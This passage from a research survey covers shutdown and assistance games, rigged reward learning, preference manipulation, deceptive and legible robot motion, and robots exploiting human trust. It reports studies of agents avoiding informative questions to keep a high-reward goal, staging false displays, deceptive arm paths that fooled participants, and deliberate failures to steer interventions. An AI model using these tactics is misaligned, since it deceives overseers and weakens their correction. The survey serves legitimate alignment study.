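The face-value learner picks the leading wording, while the Bayesian robot picks the clear one, although that wording gets approval much less often. The Bayesian robot prefers the leading wording to the coin-toss one only because it already thinks the action is good and must follow her answer. If it could decide after hearing her, either of these two wordings would be worth 1 to it, the same as not asking. It cannot raise its average belief by choosing a wording, so it gains only from questions that help it tell whether the action is good or bad.

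The equality describes the robot's own forecast, which can be wrong. If the robot thinks the leading wording works like the clear one, its estimate will average about 80% after the answer, although it has learned nothing. The robot doesn't foresee this change, so that isn't why it chooses the leading wording. But it ends up overconfident, which gives it less reason to ask next time.

A system rewarded for approval doesn't need to make any such mistake. In a small model from *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without advice, she always chooses the hard one. Her adviser is rewarded for her approval, and she approves more of the same answer once she relies on the adviser. The adviser's best policy can therefore switch from answering her to building her reliance.

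### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while they are already pursuing it. A learning process, in their sense, gives the probability of each possible reward function R after any history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if the environment μ fixes the goal and the history only helps the agent find out which environment it is in:

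P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | history), summed over the environments μ

A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions affect the average reward function it expects to end up with, and unriggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a Bayesian robot's expected posterior equals its prior. The robot's learning process in an assistance game is uninfluenceable because the human's preferences are drawn at random before play begins.

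In their example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks only one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1.

| What the child knows about the parents | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but on either career | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, at even odds | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
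| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child picks its own goal by picking which parent to ask. When the parents answer independently, the child can't make any goal more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if they happen to disagree, its goal still depends on whom it asked, so no fact about the world settled the goal beforehand.

An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a coin flip that decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of making that colour win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals but not the colours, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win, and vice versa. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

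They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goal after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. The theorem requires a rich enough set of possible environments, and the set of all deterministic ones is always enough. The counterpart may need odd goals. In the case of the independent parents, a child whose parents would both say "banker" gets a goal of 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's. Because the optimal behaviour is the same, the chess agent's uninfluenceable counterpart would make the swap too. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects the human only if the robot's goal is fixed by what she really wants.

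Riggable processes can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every goal it might have. Suppose the mother says banker, the father says doctor, and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both goals. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either goal alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward in this way.

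They then trained agents on a small grid, with money one step north of the start, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it reached, and gave the two goals equal probability if it reached neither. A second agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

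| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career | Asks the father, obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Independent, at even odds | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
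| Both say doctor | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The case in which both parents say doctor matters most for the shutdown decision. The agent can predict the answer, and it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the goal with the lower reward. In the off-switch game, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to consult the human, but this agent deliberately stays uncertain by not asking.

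The second agent illustrates the fix, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to pursue the goal somebody would have written there had nobody switched the agent on. The fix works for any learning process, but designers have to define its terms in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting a robot's goal therefore give it a reason to influence their corrections.

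### Staging a choice

A Bayesian robot with a fixed goal can still gain from informative answers, and it may deceive the human to get them. Emmons and colleagues describe a woman who picks one of two machines on a computing cluster for a job. Each machine specialises in graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs) and is made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the maker, but the robot knows neither preference. Her pick is worth 1 if it is her favourite of the machines on offer and 0 otherwise. Later, the robot picks a machine for her, and its pick is worth 10 if it gets the type right and 0 otherwise.

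If both machines on offer are CPU machines, her pick reveals only which maker she prefers. The robot can alter the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU machine, and then her pick reveals whether she prefers CPU or GPU machines, which matters later. Suppose her two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way.

| What the robot does | Her job now | The later job | Total |
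|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the two CPU machines as they are | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Makes one look like a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Asks for her preference, at no cost | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false display is observation interference, but the robot isn't trying to get a particular answer, and its expected posterior equals its prior here too. It gives up 0.5 now to gain 5 later. With these odds, it would stage the choice whenever the later job was worth more than 1.

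She could give the robot the same information without interference if the two agreed that she picks the first machine when she prefers GPUs and the second when she prefers CPUs. This is also worth 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because she would have to ignore which machine she likes better. They say that a human acts naively if she takes what is best for her immediately whenever her choice has no effect on the state of the world, even if another choice would tell the robot more. Their Proposition 5.2 states that in some games, every optimal policy pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or a robot that interferes, both in single actions and in its policy as a whole. In the cluster game, a naive human and an interfering robot form an optimal pair.

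Letting the robot send her messages doesn't change this, because the missing information is hers. By Theorem 5.3, if both players can send each other everything they know, some optimal pair has a naive human and no interference. In the example, asking her yields 0.5 more than staging the choice. But the theorem assumes that sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff. If the time and attention a question takes from her reduce it by more than 0.5, staging is better. Emmons and colleagues have in mind cases like this, where the robot faces many decisions and asking about each would be a nuisance.

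The staged choice also meets the causal definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues use. She acts as though one machine had GPUs, and the robot, which knows that it doesn't, set up the display to get that choice. Knowing the robot's policy wouldn't help her much. If real GPU machines are on offer half the time, half of the GPU machines she sees are real, and she still does best to choose by type.

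A robot could stage a shutdown decision in the same way. To learn what the human would allow without risking a real mistake, it could propose an action it does not intend to carry out and see whether she stops it. The original game rules this out by assuming that the robot's proposals are truthful.

### When what she wants can change

A robot may misread the human even if she is open with it, because she may still be finding out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes someone trying different ways to arrange a desk. A robot that assumes she already knows the best arrangement will infer the wrong preferences from her experiments.

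The Bayesian argument fails if the robot can change what the human wants. In the running example, waiting for a flawless human is worth 3, and no influence can raise the payoff above that as long as U is fixed. Suppose the robot can make her value the action at +5, whatever she thought before. If the robot counts her new preferences, changing her is worth 5. She then allows the action without any error or false belief, so even perfect rationality would not prevent this. If the robot counts her old preferences, changing her is worth only 1, because she will allow the action even when she would once have been right to refuse it.

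Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting a system's actions change a person's reward function as well as the world. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first (−100), but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys it (+100 each time). Showing him the theories for H steps yields a total of 100·(H − 2), counting his reward as he feels it at each step, so a system that maximizes this total converts him if it plans three or more steps ahead. They prove a general version for cases where only one change of preferences is possible and it is irreversible. Such a system, with a long enough horizon, will bring about the change if the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the unchanged person could have.

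Other ways of scoring have their own problems. If only Bob's final preferences count, the system converts him even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues liken this to standard training from human feedback, in which people judge an output after it has influenced them. If only his initial preferences count, the system doesn't convert him, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one by pulling him back when he drifts away. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

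A system that acts on a person's initial preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original wish makes him a poet and keeps him one even after he comes to hate it. Shorter planning horizons don't reliably help either, because a system that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait that a system planning further ahead would avoid.

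Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every set of preferences the person might come to have would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing. The proposal would also rule out a tutor or therapist whose work some version of the client would resent. They argue that the numbers alone can't determine which changes are legitimate, since the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks welcome.

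Later work mostly tries to specify which changes in people's preferences a system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a system should follow legitimate changes, such as a judgement someone reaches after weighing all the information, and may ignore others. In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying a system more closely to people's past preferences makes the population worse off, so the paper proposes that the system update quickly. But a robot that quickly adopts the human's new preferences as its standard also gains by changing them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting preferences change from round to round but fixing the whole sequence before play begins, so the robot cannot influence it.

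*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that no such separation exists, because people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. It cites experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when told its survival rate but not when told the equivalent death rate. On this view, the Bayesian robot's clear question helps form the preference it was meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how a system influences preferences over time, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection. Someone would still have to judge which reflection is free of the system's influence.

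*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking with a language model for at most ten minutes moved people's reported priorities towards personal concerns. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a control group that saw AI material without interacting, a small to medium effect. The design can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time and reflection it involved, and the shift was temporary. A robot that asks about a person's values at the end of such a chat could therefore record a preference that the person no longer holds when the robot acts.

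## Legible and deceptive robot movements

The human also learns about the robot from what it does. If she wants water and the robot's arm starts towards the bleach, she can stop it in time even if the robot has told her nothing. A robot that can predict what she will infer from its movements can choose them to lead her to a particular inference. Anca Dragan, who later co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", worked out with other roboticists how to plan such movements.

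### Reading a goal from half a path

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictability from legibility in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the beginning of the path.

The model of the observer is based on the psychological principle that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, such as its length. The observer assigns each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), so the lowest-cost path is the most predictable. This is much like the Boltzmann model of the noisy human with the roles exchanged, since the human now assumes that the robot usually picks the better option.

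Suppose the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, and write V_G(X) for the cost of the cheapest path from a point X to a goal G. The observer's probability for G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G)·exp( V_G(S) − C(path so far) − V_G(Q) )

The exponent is minus the extra cost of going to G this way instead of directly. A goal becomes less likely if the path so far would look like a detour on the way to it.

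The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's actual goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t)·f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration, so early moments count for more. This suits a human with an off switch, since she usually loses less by stopping a robot early. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this score, with path length as the cost.

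Suppose two bottles stand 5 units in front of a robot's hand, one a unit to the left of centre and the other a unit to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand bottle, and the observer starts with equal odds. If the hand moves in a straight line, then halfway there it is 2.55 units from the right-hand bottle and 2.92 from the left-hand one. From this difference of 0.37, the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of only 59%. If the hand instead swings out to 2 units right of centre by that point, the distances are 2.69 and 3.91, and the probability rises to 77%. This path is 16% longer and less predictable, but more legible.

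### How much exaggeration people understand

In the model, swinging further out always raises the probability. A hand that swung 10 units to the right would raise it to 87%, but its path would be almost four times as long as the straight one, and a real observer would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed this problem in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), when they built a planner that starts from the most predictable path and bends it step by step to raise the score. They added a limit, β, on the path's cost and tested how high it should be.

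The experiment recruited 320 people online and yielded 297 usable responses. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two targets and stopped it when confident of the target. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct ones scored more the earlier they came. The test compared the direct path with paths for six values of β from 10 to 320. Every path with β of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the direct one. The average score peaked at a β of 40 but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not fall significantly at higher values.

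With the largest limits, people either guessed at the start or waited until the end, so the average score was little help in understanding the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a path and asked them to predict the target. People were more accurate and more confident with a β of 40 than with the direct path or a β of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to believe the robot was going to neither target.

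Legible motion has other limits. When three targets stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend either way would suggest a neighbouring target. Near an obstacle, the planner may steer the robot closer to it than people expect, to rule out another target. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) points out that earlier planners assumed an observer who sees everything, whereas real people watch from one place and may misjudge the movement.

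### Making the wrong goal look likely

A robot can use the same model to hide its goal. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014) had the robot minimise the probability that the observer assigns to its actual goal. Their 2015 paper, *Deceptive robot motion*, extends this work and reports seven studies.

They first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In 67% of cases, the novices exaggerated the movement towards the wrong target before turning to the right one. In 14% they switched back and forth, and in 5% they kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible. The planner can reproduce these three strategies by optimising the probability of a decoy, of alternating targets, or of a tie, respectively.

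In an online test with 313 usable responses, each person saw part of one path and guessed the target. Exaggeration deceived people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were still sure the robot was heading for one target. The exaggerated path also fooled people when a real robot arm performed it. Some of them reasoned as the model assumes, saying the first part of the movement would have been inefficient if the arm were reaching for the other bottle.

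To find out how people react to being deceived, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that a robot was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a deceptive movement. Seven people thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three attributed it to the mechanics of the arm. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell, and ratings of its skill as an opponent rose. With so few people, any comparison between those who thought the robot meant to deceive them and those who didn't is only suggestive.

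Deception by exaggeration also became less effective with repetition. Over six rounds with 51 people, the exaggerated path fooled everyone the first time, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%, but by the last round the ambiguous path worked better. A robot that deceived in the first round and then chose at random between deceptive and legible paths fooled more people overall than either. The participants saw where the robot ended up after every guess, so they could learn to distrust it, but one deception may be enough if the human can't undo the action.

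People who suspect deception can misjudge honest robots too. In an experiment in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), people who knew that an agent might be deceiving them judged even the honest agent deceptive, on average, early in its path.

### What the robot wants her to see

Suppose that in the two-bottle example, one bottle holds the medicine the human needs, worth +5 to her, and the other holds something harmful, worth −15. She can stop the robot at any point before its hand is halfway to the bottle. With these stakes, she should let it continue only if she is at least 75% sure that it is reaching for the medicine. The robot reaches for the right-hand bottle and can bend its path either way.

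The table compares two robots that both want what is best for her. One is 60% sure that she needs the right-hand bottle and trusts her to know which one she needs. The other is 90% sure that she needs the right-hand bottle but knows that she is convinced she needs the left-hand one. Each payoff is an average weighted by that robot's own beliefs, before any deduction for a longer path.

| Path to the right-hand bottle | Extra length | Her estimate, halfway, that it is going right | Robot that trusts her | Robot that thinks she is mistaken |
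|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0% | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| Bends right | 16% | 77% | 3 | 0 |
| Bends left | 39% | 23% | −6 | 3 |

The robot that trusts the human bends right, because she then lets it continue exactly when it should. It would accept a deduction of up to 3 for bending. A straight path is worth nothing to the robot, since the human can't tell which bottle it is reaching for and stops it either way. If the harmful bottle were worth only −5, she would let the robot continue even with a 50% chance that it was reaching for that bottle, so the straight path would be legible enough.

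The robot that thinks the human is mistaken bends left, for the same reason that a robot might hide a report that would change her mind but not its own. By her beliefs, this movement is worth −15. The robot gains nothing by misleading her if it can disable the off switch instead. An ambiguous path wouldn't help it, because she stops the robot if she is only 50% sure, though a less careful observer would be easier to fool.

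A robot that only wants to finish its task would also bend left whenever it expected her to object, and, as with withheld reports, she could not tell the two robots apart. The deceptive path is longer than the legible one here, so the penalty for movement discourages the deceptive path more. But the penalty favours the straight path most, so a robot can leave her uninformed just by saving effort, without trying to hide its goal.

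These calculations assume that the human takes each movement at face value. If she reasons about why the robot moves as it does, she may interpret the bend differently. Dragan and Srinivasa also raise the possibility of training people over time to expect a particular kind of movement, which would change the observer model.

### Experiments with people who can intervene

Supervising a robot is harder than watching a dot on a screen. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and raised their trust and comfort. In more recent experiments, people could take over from the robot.

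*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that help a person steer a robotic arm with a joystick. The robot guesses which object she wants and helps her towards it, but an efficient movement may leave her unsure which object it has guessed. Liu and colleagues made the robot favour movements that would be likely if she wanted the guessed object and unlikely if she wanted any other. In a simulation, 20 people steered towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through, the experimenters asked them whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

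| Robot's movement | People who thought it had understood | People who named its inferred target correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 38% | 54% |
| Moderately legible | 96% | 96% |
| Strongly legible | 99% | 99% |

With the efficient movement, people identified the target correctly little more than half the time. The strongest setting brought almost no further improvement, and some people found it too assertive. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible assistance reduced joystick effort by 27% but took 12% longer.

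These results bear closely on shutdown because the robot reveals what it believes the human wants, which she needs to know to correct it. However, the same system reduces her share of control from 60% to as little as 20% as it grows more confident and nears the target. If it is confidently wrong, she may notice the error sooner but find it harder to steer the robot away. Liu and colleagues did not test this case, but acknowledge that legible assistance could make a wrong belief harder to ignore.

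The robot also has to reveal the intention that matters to the person, and the person has to be paying attention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) studied robots that meet people in hallways, where a person may care more about which side the robot will pass on than about its destination. The effect of legible motion depended on which intention the robot showed and on whether the person was distracted.

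The experiment closest to the shutdown decision gives little evidence that legible motion makes people better overseers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to watch a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it aside when it was about to fail. The arm moved legibly, efficiently or misleadingly, and without intervention it would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its 64 trials. Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to intervene. With ten people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

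The robot's record mattered more. People failed to correct 11% of the impending failures of the error-prone robot and 3% of those of the competent one, and they needlessly corrected 2% and 10% of the successful movements. When the arm moved legibly or efficiently, they let the error-prone robot get within about 4% of the end of its path before stepping in, but stopped the competent one with about 15% left. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. (The exact sizes need care. If people missed 11% of the 48 failures the error-prone robot was heading for, about a quarter of its uncorrected trials should have been failures, but the paper reports 4%.)

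Wang and colleagues advise designers to consider having robots make occasional deliberate mistakes when little is at stake, so that people spend less effort on needless corrections. If their explanation is right, these mistakes would also make overseers slower to stop a robot that was really about to fail.

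## Teaching and interpretation over repeated interaction

A person watching a robot arm infers its goal from how it moves. When a human and a robot work together for longer, each learns from the other, because actions that do part of the job also reveal something about whoever took them. The human can choose her actions to teach the robot what she wants, and the robot can choose its early actions with her later shutdown decision in mind.

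### Why an expert is not the best teacher

In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot watches a person and infers her goal, assuming she acts as she would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that a person who knows the robot is learning can do better than acting as she would alone.

A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

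If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two of whichever item she prefers, and the robot's best response is to make 90 of the same. The robot makes 50 of each only if she makes one of each. When θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and the robot's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth 1, but the robot's mixed batch adds 50, for a total of 51. So she does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent. This is true whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

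Averaged over all values of θ, this raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, since she is seldom that close to indifferent. Teaching matters more when the robot has more to learn. In a simulation with 500 randomly drawn goals, the human steered around a grid in which some places were worth more than others. The robot chose better on its own after watching a teacher, who visited the other good places as well as the best one, than after watching an expert, who went straight to the best place and stayed there. The robot also learned more if it expected the human's choices to be somewhat noisy, because many different goals lead to the same perfect path.

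### A teacher and a robot that knows she is teaching

A robot can do better still if it knows that the human is teaching it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) call a robot pragmatic if it interprets the human's actions as chosen to inform it. They look for an equilibrium between a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human, who chooses her actions to teach the robot.

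Let Q be the total payoff the human and robot can expect from now on. It depends on the state of the world s, the robot's belief b about the human's goal, her action a_H, the robot's action a_R and her true goal θ. Each turn has four parts.

1. The human sees what the robot is doing and picks her own action, with a probability that rises with its value:

   π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β·Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

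   Here a large β means that she is nearly rational. She teaches because Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot.
2. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using that same formula as the likelihood of her action:

   b′(θ) ∝ π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ)·b(θ)

3. The robot picks the action with the highest average Q, weighted by what it believes about her goal.
4. The value of the turn is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the next turn, which starts from the belief b′:

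   Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ·E[Q at the next turn]

The definitions are circular because the human's action depends on Q, Q depends on what the robot will conclude from that action, and the robot's conclusion depends on how likely she was to take it. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for her behaviour and the robot's interpretation together at each turn, working backwards from the last turn.

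They tried this in a simulated kitchen. In one case, the human wants soup and the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Instead of adding spinach, she waits. A robot that interprets her literally, as if she were acting alone, doesn't understand and the meal fails. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and makes soup. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

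| Simulated human | Acts as if alone, literal robot | Teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

These simulated humans behave exactly as the robot's model predicts. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) varied whether the human matched the robot's model in a similar kitchen task. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. A very preliminary pilot with real people suggested that they do teach.

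### When the signal means "stop"

Fisac and colleagues point out that a game can have several such equilibria. Suppose the human can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The obvious convention is to press blue for the blue object, but pressing blue for the red object works just as well if both players expect it. People usually settle on the convention that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

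Waiting has no obvious meaning. In the first kitchen example, the human waits when she wants soup. In an example from Malik and colleagues, she waits when she wants a sandwich and starts on the tomatoes when she wants soup. Someone who freezes because she has seen something dangerous also does nothing, and either robot would take that as a food order and keep cooking.

In the running example, suppose the robot might mistake her "stop" for "go" and her "go" for "stop". A mismatch has the same effect as a wrong answer, even if she never makes a mistake, so the thresholds for her errors also apply to mismatches. The robot that is 60% sure of its action does better by acting without asking if it thinks a mismatch is more than 40% likely. For the robot that is 99% sure, the threshold is 1%.

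Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a human to follow her half of an optimal policy pair. A switch that cuts the power avoids this problem because it works however the robot interprets the press.

### Corrigible in one round

The equilibrium is usually too hard to compute while the robot is working. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies games in which computing it is easy. In the paper's example, a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player adds one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

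A human who wants A and acts as if alone puts her block at the side. If she wants B, she is equally likely to put it in either place. Suppose the robot thought beforehand that she wanted A with probability b. After a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to

2b / (1 + b)

and no higher, however rational it thinks she is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and completes that. Whatever she does, she gets B.

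To overcome this, the pragmatic robot works through a short chain of reasoning. It imagines a human who acts as if alone, then a slightly noisy literal robot that learns from her, and then a human who teaches that literal robot. For b = 0.2 and the noise level used in the paper's plots, the teaching human would expect these payoffs:

| Her block | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
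| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She puts her block at the side if she wants A and on top if she wants B. The pragmatic robot can tell from the placement which shape she wants, and completes it. This works only if the imagined robot is noisy, because a noiseless one would complete B in either case, and she would have no reason to prefer either placement.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game action-separable if each goal has teaching actions that no other goal shares, and if the human and robot do as well using them as they would if the robot knew the goal from the start. They prove that in such games this single chain of reasoning yields an optimal policy pair. Their algorithm checks both conditions and lists which actions signal each goal. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The experiments are calculations on the block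 example, with no human participants. The literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approaches certainty as the human becomes more rational. With a noisy human, the gain can disappear. For b = 0.2 and β = 1, the pragmatic robot gives A a probability of only 31% after a block at the side, and still builds B.

"Corrigible" has a narrower meaning here than in the work on shutdown: the human can get any of the possible shapes built, whatever the robot believed at first. The example has no off switch. If "stop building" were a third goal, her two placements couldn't signal all three goals separately, so she would need another action. The paper sets aside odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others, but notes that a robot would typically respond to one by losing confidence and doing nothing. Such a move would be a kind of stop signal, though not one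 the human and robot had agreed on.

### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic robot misreads a human who isn't trying to teach it. In the block example, with b = 0.2, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails in the top row because a human who wants B puts her block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for A.

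*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that the same order holds in every game with a shared payoff. A pragmatic robot with a human who acts as if alone never does better than a literal robot with a human who teaches. The proof starts with a teaching human and a pragmatic robot and changes one of them at a time. Replacing the pragmatic robot with a literal one can't help, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human. Having the human stop teaching can't help, because she teaches in order to do better with the literal robot. Switching back to the pragmatic robot can't help either, because the literal robot is the best response to a human who acts as if alone.

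Milli and Dragan also tested the literal and pragmatic robots on demonstrations by 60 people, who had to cross a grid with tiles that might be safe or dangerous. Half of the conditions paid people only for their own route. The other half told them that a learner would watch and that they would also earn the learner's points. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rules slightly more accurately, though the difference wasn't significant. Only 70% of those people fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone acting alone. This mixture explains part of the pragmatic robot's poor performance, but in simulations with the same mixture it still beat the literal robot, so people must also differ from the model in other ways. Even a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals.

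Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control because it responds more to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. In the block example, this is true only if the human learns how the robot interprets her actions, which lets her get either shape.

The same mistake can lead a robot to treat silence as approval. Suppose a robot is 60% sure its action is good. It starts work, assuming the human is watching and will interrupt at once if she objects. When she says nothing, it becomes certain that the action is good. If she was looking only half the time, the correct probability is 75%.

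### A robot that exploits trust

The human also learns from the robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a human who doesn't know the robot's goal and learns about it from what the robot does. In the paper, a trusting human assumes that the robot behaves as it would if she already knew its goal, in which case it would have no reason to choose actions to influence her beliefs about that goal.

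In one example, a human and a robot set a table in two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they don't carry at the same time. Both want many plates on the table, and each would rather the other carried them. Carrying u plates in a turn reduces the robot's payoff by 0.2u² and the human's by 0.25u². If the human knew this, the robot would carry two plates in each turn. But if the robot brings only one plate at first, a trusting human concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two plates in the second turn.

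| | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the robot's goal | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| She trusts the robot | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A human who reasons about the robot's strategy knows that it might bring one plate just to get her to help. Knowing this protects her only if she already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot. Then one plate doesn't change her mind, and the robot carries all four. If she had no idea at first how hard carrying was, one plate is still evidence that it is hard, so she brings the other two, as the trusting human does, even though she knows the robot might be misleading her.

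Losey and Sadigh also had ten volunteers balance a simulated pendulum with a robot that was rewarded for keeping them involved. When the robot tipped the pendulum at the start, people did more of the work. They reported understanding the robot about as well as an ordinary one, but were much less likely to recognize that it aimed to keep the pendulum upright.

These robots mislead people because their goals differ from the human's, but a robot that shares her goal can also have reason to manage her trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot cleared a table of plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass while a person could step in at any point. People who didn't trust the robot stopped it at the wine glass, so it learned to build trust by moving the bottles first, and people intervened less. When the robot was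 likely to drop the glass and the person trusted it too much, its best plan was to fail with the bottles on purpose so that she would step in. Both plans change whether she overrides the robot, and both benefit her as long as the robot is right about its own ability.

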